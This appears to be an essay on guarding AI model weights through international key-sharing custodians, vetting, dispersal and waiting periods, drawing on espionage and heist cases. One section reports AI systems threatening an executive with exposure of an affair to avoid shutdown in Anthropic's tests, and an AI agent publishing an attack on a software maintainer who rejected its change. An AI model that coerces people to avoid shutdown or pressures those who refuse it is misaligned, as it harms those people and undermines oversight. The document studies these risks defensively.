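Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 1,000 of them from a rival state. One in 1,000 of this group works for a foreign intelligence service, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. On average the company would employ 1.4 spies, and dismissing everyone from the rival state would remove one of them along with 999 innocent people. If that state were China, the company would lose many of its best researchers, since China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. The foreign service would then look for recruits among the remaining 4,000.

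Many of them would be Americans, as were Walker, Ames, Hanssen and Snowden. Citizenship is also a poor test because it can change. Alfozan was due for his naturalisation interview four weeks after his arrest, and a rule against foreign nationals would have stopped applying to him if he had become a citizen.

American employers generally may not choose staff by national origin. A separate law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship status, though people on temporary work visas have less protection. Employers can restrict a job when a law, regulation or government contract requires it. But in 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department said the company's export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

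Screening can also lead investigators to suspect innocent people. From 2018 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The department ended the programme the following month, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. People who feel that their employer already suspects them have less reason to report an approach from their home country's intelligence service.

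Employees can find it hard to raise concerns about spying. Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI's personnel department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and has said that his security concerns were not the reason. Outsiders cannot determine whether they were, but a company that monitors its staff closely can use what it finds against critics as well as spies.

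Vetting people according to their access avoids much of the unfairness of vetting them by nationality. Everyone who can copy weights or change the limits on outgoing data would undergo the same checks regardless of nationality, and people without such access would not. An international custodian would have no alternative, since its members would never agree to a list of suspect nationalities that included their own.

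### AI systems that put pressure on people

So far the attackers have been people, even when they used AI to break into accounts. An AI system might also persuade or threaten the staff who guard it, either because someone instructed it to or because it has a goal its developers did not intend.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The second result is more convincing because people had to give up money, not just tell a researcher that they had changed their minds.

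Some of the same researchers had already run a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Conversations changed opinions much more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Packing them with factual claims made them more persuasive, but the models that did this most persuasively tended to be less accurate.

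These participants had no training and little at stake. Key holders would know that opening the model is a serious act, and they could check a claim before voting. But they would probably read long technical arguments for opening it, some of which AI may have written.

If a human advocate had a 20% chance of persuading each of nine key holders, independently, the chance of persuading at least six would be about 0.3%. An advocate three times as persuasive would have a 60% chance with each holder and about a 48% chance of persuading at least six. This is only an illustration, since key holders are not being asked for a donation, and they would all hear the same arguments, so their decisions would probably not be independent.

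A custodian could require requests to be short and in a fixed form, and have people from a state that opposes the session write a reply. It could also forbid holders to discuss a pending request with any AI system, though it would have trouble enforcing this when they are at home.

Threats by AI are known mostly from tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model was an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and most of the other leading models did so in more than half. The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

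In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on AI agents that had pressured a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, had a similar experience that February. After he rejected a change submitted by an AI agent, the agent searched his past contributions for material and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It was unclear how much the agent's anonymous operator had steered it.

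Shambaugh did not give in, and the attack was clumsy. But a maintainer, like a key holder, can refuse something that an AI system, or the person running it, wants. Researchers have also discussed the possibility that an AI system could win over a security engineer at the company that runs it.

An AI system can contact all nine holders at once, at almost no cost, and keep writing to them for months, while a human recruiter has to travel and risks arrest each time. A custodian could reduce this risk by keeping the holders' contact details private and routing messages about their duties through a single office that logs them. The office would need protection too, because whoever controlled it would decide what the holders heard.

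## What vetting, shared control, dispersal and delay achieved across the cases

In most of the eight cases the attackers needed very few people. The table gives one or two incidents for each.

| Case | What people guarded | Attacker | Pressure | People turned | Unnoticed for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet root key | The key at the top of the domain name system | None known | None known | None known, and the rules require seven | – | – |
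| Walker | US Navy cipher keys | The KGB | Money, after he volunteered | One, who recruited three more | 17 years | His former wife |
| Northern Bank and Securitas | Banknotes | Robbers | Hostage-taking | Two in Belfast, one in Tonbridge | About a day; about eight hours | Alarms after the gangs had left |
| US nuclear weapons | Weapons and launch codes | No outsider | Pressure for perfect test scores | 92 officers who cheated or kept silent | Unclear | Text messages found in a drug inquiry |
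| Ronin and Bybit | Cryptocurrency | Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea | Deception | One employee; one software developer | Six days; half an hour | A customer's complaint; the missing money |
| UN inspectors in Iraq and the International Criminal Court | Inspection work; war crimes evidence | Reportedly the United States; Russia | Hidden antennas; a planted intern | None | Three years; stopped on arrival | Press reports; Dutch intelligence |
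| Crypto AG | Foreign governments' messages | The CIA and the BND | Secret ownership of the supplier | A few managers | Nearly 50 years | A leaked CIA history |
| Google | AI trade secrets, but not weights | Its own engineer | Prospects at a start-up | One | 19 months | Google's questions about his uploads |

How long an attack stayed hidden depended mostly on whether the attacker took something or copied it. Banks and cryptocurrency companies noticed missing money within days. Copying went unnoticed for months or decades because the originals were still in place. The true durations are probably longer, since the table leaves out undiscovered operations.

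No attacker in these cases is known to have separately bribed or threatened three holders into using a shared control. The Ronin thieves needed five signatures and got them by deceiving one employee. This suggests that a high threshold leads attackers to look for a way around the holders. The cases don't show whether the holders would have resisted, because the attackers usually had an easier route.

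### What vetting caught and missed

A larger sample gives a rough idea of how many insiders vetting could have caught. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015), a study for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, covers 23 high-value robberies and attempts involving 27 insiders. Eleven of the insiders were coerced and four didn't know they were helping, so an investigator would have found no disloyalty in those 15.

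Of the other 12, five joined the organisation or became its customers in order to rob it, four saw an opportunity once they were inside, and three agreed to join a plot. Checks before hiring could at best have caught the first five. Catching the other seven would have required checks on people already in their posts.

Coercion is far more common in this sample than among the American spies Herbig studied, where it was a motive in about 5% of cases. Some of the difference arises because this sample includes staff threatened with a gun during robberies. But a state that wanted an AI model would need to succeed only once, as a robber does, so the model's key holders may face more coercion than the espionage figures suggest.

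Vetting worked best against problems that build up slowly and leave records, such as the drug use and misconduct that the American nuclear program screened out, or Aldrich Ames's bank deposits. But people who know when the checks happen can avoid them. Bunn and Sagan report that Robert Hanssen avoided transfers within the FBI that would have required a polygraph. A custodian should run checks at unpredictable times, not only when someone changes jobs.

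Vetting junior staff can also protect senior ones. Emir Hysenaj got his job at the Securitas depot after a ten-minute interview, according to Lafleur and colleagues. According to teaching material from Sandia National Laboratories, he probably gave the gang information about the manager they later kidnapped. A better check on Hysenaj might have made the kidnapping harder to plan, whereas no background check on the manager could have prevented it.

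### When shared control held

Shared control works when the second person is free to refuse and can tell that something is wrong. In a robbery of a Chase Manhattan bank, one manager used disguised language to warn another by telephone, and the second manager, who was elsewhere, called the police. About 14 hours later, the robbers were waiting for an aeroplane in a limousine driven by an FBI agent. One robber died and the police captured another.

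In the cases where shared control failed, the holders were linked by something the rule did not account for: the gang in Belfast, the signing software at Bybit, the company behind four of Ronin's validators and the commanders at Malmstrom.

Stress can also leave a holder unable to cooperate. Robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse in London soaked an employee in petrol, and he was so frightened that he couldn't remember his recently changed combinations. The inner vaults stayed shut, but the robbers found gold worth about $86 million in the outer one. A duress procedure that requires someone to remember a special code could fail for the same reason. Treating a missed routine call as a warning might be safer.

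### When dispersal added independence

Spreading key holders across countries helps only if they don't all depend on the same country, supplier or services. The root key officers' credentials are all in one country, more than 120 governments used Crypto AG's products, and American sanctions affected judges of several nationalities through the same banks and software companies.

The recovery shares for the root key are better dispersed because their holders choose where to keep them. American missile capsules are also separate enough for one crew to stop another's launch. Neither arrangement is known to have faced the kind of attack it guards against, so the evidence for their strength comes from their design.

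The arithmetic shows why this matters. With a 6-of-9 key and an independent 5% risk to each holder, the yearly chance that six or more fall is about 1.2 in a million. Suppose instead that in 1% of years a single cause, such as a war or a flaw in everyone's security modules, raises each holder's risk to 50%. In such a year, the chance that at least six fall equals the chance of getting at least six heads from nine coin tosses:

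(84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 512 = 25.4%

Multiplying by 1% gives a yearly chance of about 0.25%, about 2,200 times the figure that assumes independence. The 1%, 5% and 50% are illustrative because nobody has measured how often such causes arise.

The average risk to each holder rises only from 5% to 5.45%, so an inspector who assessed the holders one at a time would find almost nothing wrong. The next table keeps this average the same and changes only how many holders each cause can affect. Each cause independently has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year.

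| Arrangement | Six or more fall, enough to open | Four or more fall, enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| One cause reaches all nine | 0.25% | 0.81% |
| Three causes, each reaching three holders | 2.0 in 100,000 | 0.21% |
| Nine causes, each reaching one holder | 1.9 in a million | 0.09% |

Dividing the holders into three groups that share nothing cuts the risk to the weights about 130-fold. Complete separation cuts it by another factor of ten, but three groups seem more achievable because it is hard to find nine states with no alliances, suppliers or banks in common.

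### What delay bought

Bank locks that delay opening by a few minutes did not stop gangs that held families overnight. Thieves emptied Drift shortly after it removed its waiting period. Neither example shows how well a delay of several days would work.

A delay helps only if someone is watching for an attack. Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, so that time was no use to the company. By contrast, police learned in advance of planned robberies at London's Millennium Dome and Heathrow Airport, and used about 100 officers in each operation to stop them, according to Lafleur and colleagues. A waiting period gives police a similar chance to intervene if someone alerts them.

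A patient spy loses little by waiting. Walker usually delivered film twice a year, and the Russian officer who tried to join the International Criminal Court had spent about 12 years building his false identity. A delay also doesn't stop data from leaving outside the approval process, as when an administrator copies files.

Removing a person's ability to open the vault protects better against kidnappers than against spies, because people without keys, such as Hysenaj and Coinbase's support workers, can still pass on information.

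Frequent false alarms can make a delay useless. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons plant. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards no longer checked every one. If key holders paused requests every week over minor doubts, police might soon fail to check a real warning.

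The ratings below are judgements based on the cases.

| Pressure | Vetting | Shared control | Independent holders | Delay of a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | Little | Some | Much | Much |
| Lasting threats to relatives | Little | Some | Much, if no single government can reach them all | Little |
| Bribery | Some | Much | Much | Little |
| Recruitment by an intelligence service | Some | Much | Much | Little |
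| Planted agent | Some | Much | Much | Little |
| Spying on the facility | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Deception | Little | Little, if all use the same software | Much, if their equipment differs | Much, if someone reads the request |

### Where the safeguards conflict

A higher threshold protects the weights better but makes it easier to block access to them. With three holders from each of three rival groups, a 6-of-9 rule lets any two groups open the model without the third. A 7-of-9 rule prevents this but lets any group block access by withholding its three votes. No threshold avoids the problem, because requiring a group's consent gives it a veto. The treaty's members would have to decide whether they fear an alliance of two groups more than a refusal by one.

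Secrecy protects holders from criminals but makes the system harder to check. The root key's volunteers are open about their role. On the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, one officer named the three colleagues who took part in a 2025 ceremony with him.

To check that holders are independent, auditors would need to know each holder's bank, equipment supplier and employer, and which countries their close relatives live in. A file with these details would also be very useful to anyone planning a kidnapping. The custodian could let a few auditors inspect the details on site and publish only their findings. It should also bar those auditors from any role in controlling the key, as IANA does.

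A key holder appointed by a government can probably count on its police for protection, which Euroclear's chief executive reportedly could not. But that government can also give her orders, and it may control her salary, her pension and her safety when she returns home.

If every holder obeys their government, six votes mean that six governments agreed, which may be what the treaty intends. But one powerful state could pressure several governments at once, as the United States has done with members of the International Criminal Court. Independent officials might resist for longer, though the UN's rules on independence did not stop Poland from imprisoning Alicja Wesołowska, a UN employee.

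As a compromise, each state could nominate several candidates and the other members could choose one of them. The state would have to protect the holder but could not dismiss her before her fixed term ended. This would reduce the state's influence but not end it, because the state could still threaten her relatives.

### Replacing the shares without changing the key

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive secret sharing*, proposed a way for holders to replace their shares regularly without changing the key, so that an attacker must obtain enough shares within a single period, such as a day or a week. Their scheme also lets the holders detect and repair damaged shares.

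In the earlier example, the line crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7, and gives three holders the shares 10, 13 and 16. The holders add a second line that crosses the axis at zero and has heights of 2, 4 and 6 at their positions. Their new shares are 12, 17 and 22, which lie on a line that still crosses the axis at 7.

A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 10, and the second holder's new share, 17, would draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 3. This is the wrong key because the two shares come from different rounds.

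If one person chose the second line and told the thief, the thief could convert old shares into new ones. *Pivot*, a 2026 design for a related system, avoids this by adding together random sets of numbers, one from each participating server. According to the paper, one honest contribution is enough to hide the result from the attacker. The servers must then erase their old shares, which a custodian may find hard to confirm because someone who secretly keeps a copy can still show an empty device.

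Holders also leave, and a new one should not receive a share that the old one still remembers. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes a way to change the group's members and threshold as well as the shares. Each current holder splits their own share and sends the pieces to the new group, so nobody has to rebuild the key during the handover.

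Replacing key shares regularly can greatly reduce the risk of compromise. If each of nine shares has an independent 5% chance of leaking each year and none are replaced, the chance that six or more leak over five years is about 0.6%. If all nine are replaced every year, the chance that six or more from the same set leak during those five years is about 6 in a million.

This calculation assumes that the thief copies each share once and then loses access. A holder who has joined the attackers would hand over every new share, as Walker did with each new key list. Replacing shares also doesn't help when one cause compromises six holders within the same period.

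Issuing new shares of a key doesn't help once a thief has rebuilt it, because the key itself doesn't change.

### A custody design based on the cases

The following design puts protection of the weights ahead of quick access. The numbers are starting points for a treaty negotiation.

- Nine people hold key shares, three from each of three groups of states. The groups should have as little in common as possible in their alliances, hardware suppliers, software and banks. Opening takes two holders from each group.
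- The weights stay in one facility, with an encrypted backup elsewhere. Holders approve a session without receiving the key or the weights, and the hardware decrypts the model only inside a protected area. A strict cap limits outgoing data.
- Every approval names the model, the purpose and the time, then expires. Holders read the request on equipment from different suppliers and compare it over a separate channel.
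- Every session waits a week. During that time someone outside the holder's workplace contacts the family, and any one holder can pause the request while police investigate. Cancelling it takes two holders from the same group.
- Nobody can shorten the wait in an emergency. Changing the holders, the waiting period or the data cap takes eight of the nine holders and three months.
- Several states' services vet every holder, administrator, contractor and cleaner with relevant access. The custodian can suspend a share without accusing anyone, and the person can appeal confidentially.
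- The holders replace their shares every month and whenever someone leaves. Vetted substitutes are ready in each group.
- The custodian keeps at least a year's money in reserve and uses suppliers from all three groups.

Requiring two holders from each group makes the model harder to steal than an ordinary 6-of-9 rule. If each group faces its own 1% chance of a bad year, with the same illustrative risks as before, the yearly chance that an attacker can open the model falls from 20 in a million to about 1.8 in a million. The chance that an attacker can block access to it rises from 0.21% to 3.6%, because turning two holders in any one group is enough.

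That is a reasonable trade-off for a model that people rarely need, since a block is usually easier to undo than a theft. For a model that hospitals or power companies used every day, 3.6% would probably be too high, and the week-long wait alone would rule out the design.

### Attacks that would still succeed

The host state could seize the facility during an approved session, when the chips hold readable weights and its soldiers would not need any key shares. The treaty could discourage a seizure by ensuring that other members found out quickly, and the chips could erase their keys when someone opened them. But a determined government with its own engineers might still recover the weights. A host with no advanced AI industry would have less use for the model, though it could pass the weights to an ally.

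The maker of the AI chips could also defeat the design, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a model. Suppliers from three groups can check one another's security modules, but only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the holders would have less choice of chipmaker.

The developer's staff may have copied the weights before the custodian received them. Some treaty proposals include chips that encrypt a model during training, which would reduce this risk. Without such chips, the custodian would have to trust that a company like Google or OpenAI had kept the weights secure for years, since it could not tell from the file whether someone had made another copy.

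A powerful state could pressure all three groups at once through sanctions, military threats or control of something they all need. If one cause raised all nine holders' risk of compromise to 50% each in 1% of years, the yearly chance of opening would be about 0.13%. Requiring two holders from each group would only halve the risk compared with an ordinary 6-of-9 rule, because the groups would no longer be independent.

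A state could also imprison relatives of two holders in each group for months. The one-week delay would not protect against this, and the custodian might not learn about all the arrests. The operation would be much harder if the holders' families lived in different countries, although a government with a large diaspora might still reach several of the families.

The design is weakest against someone who only wants to block the model. Two holders in one group could refuse, and their government could legally reject every proposed substitute, claiming safety concerns. If the other members let themselves override the refusal, they would also give an attacker a way to open the model without that group.
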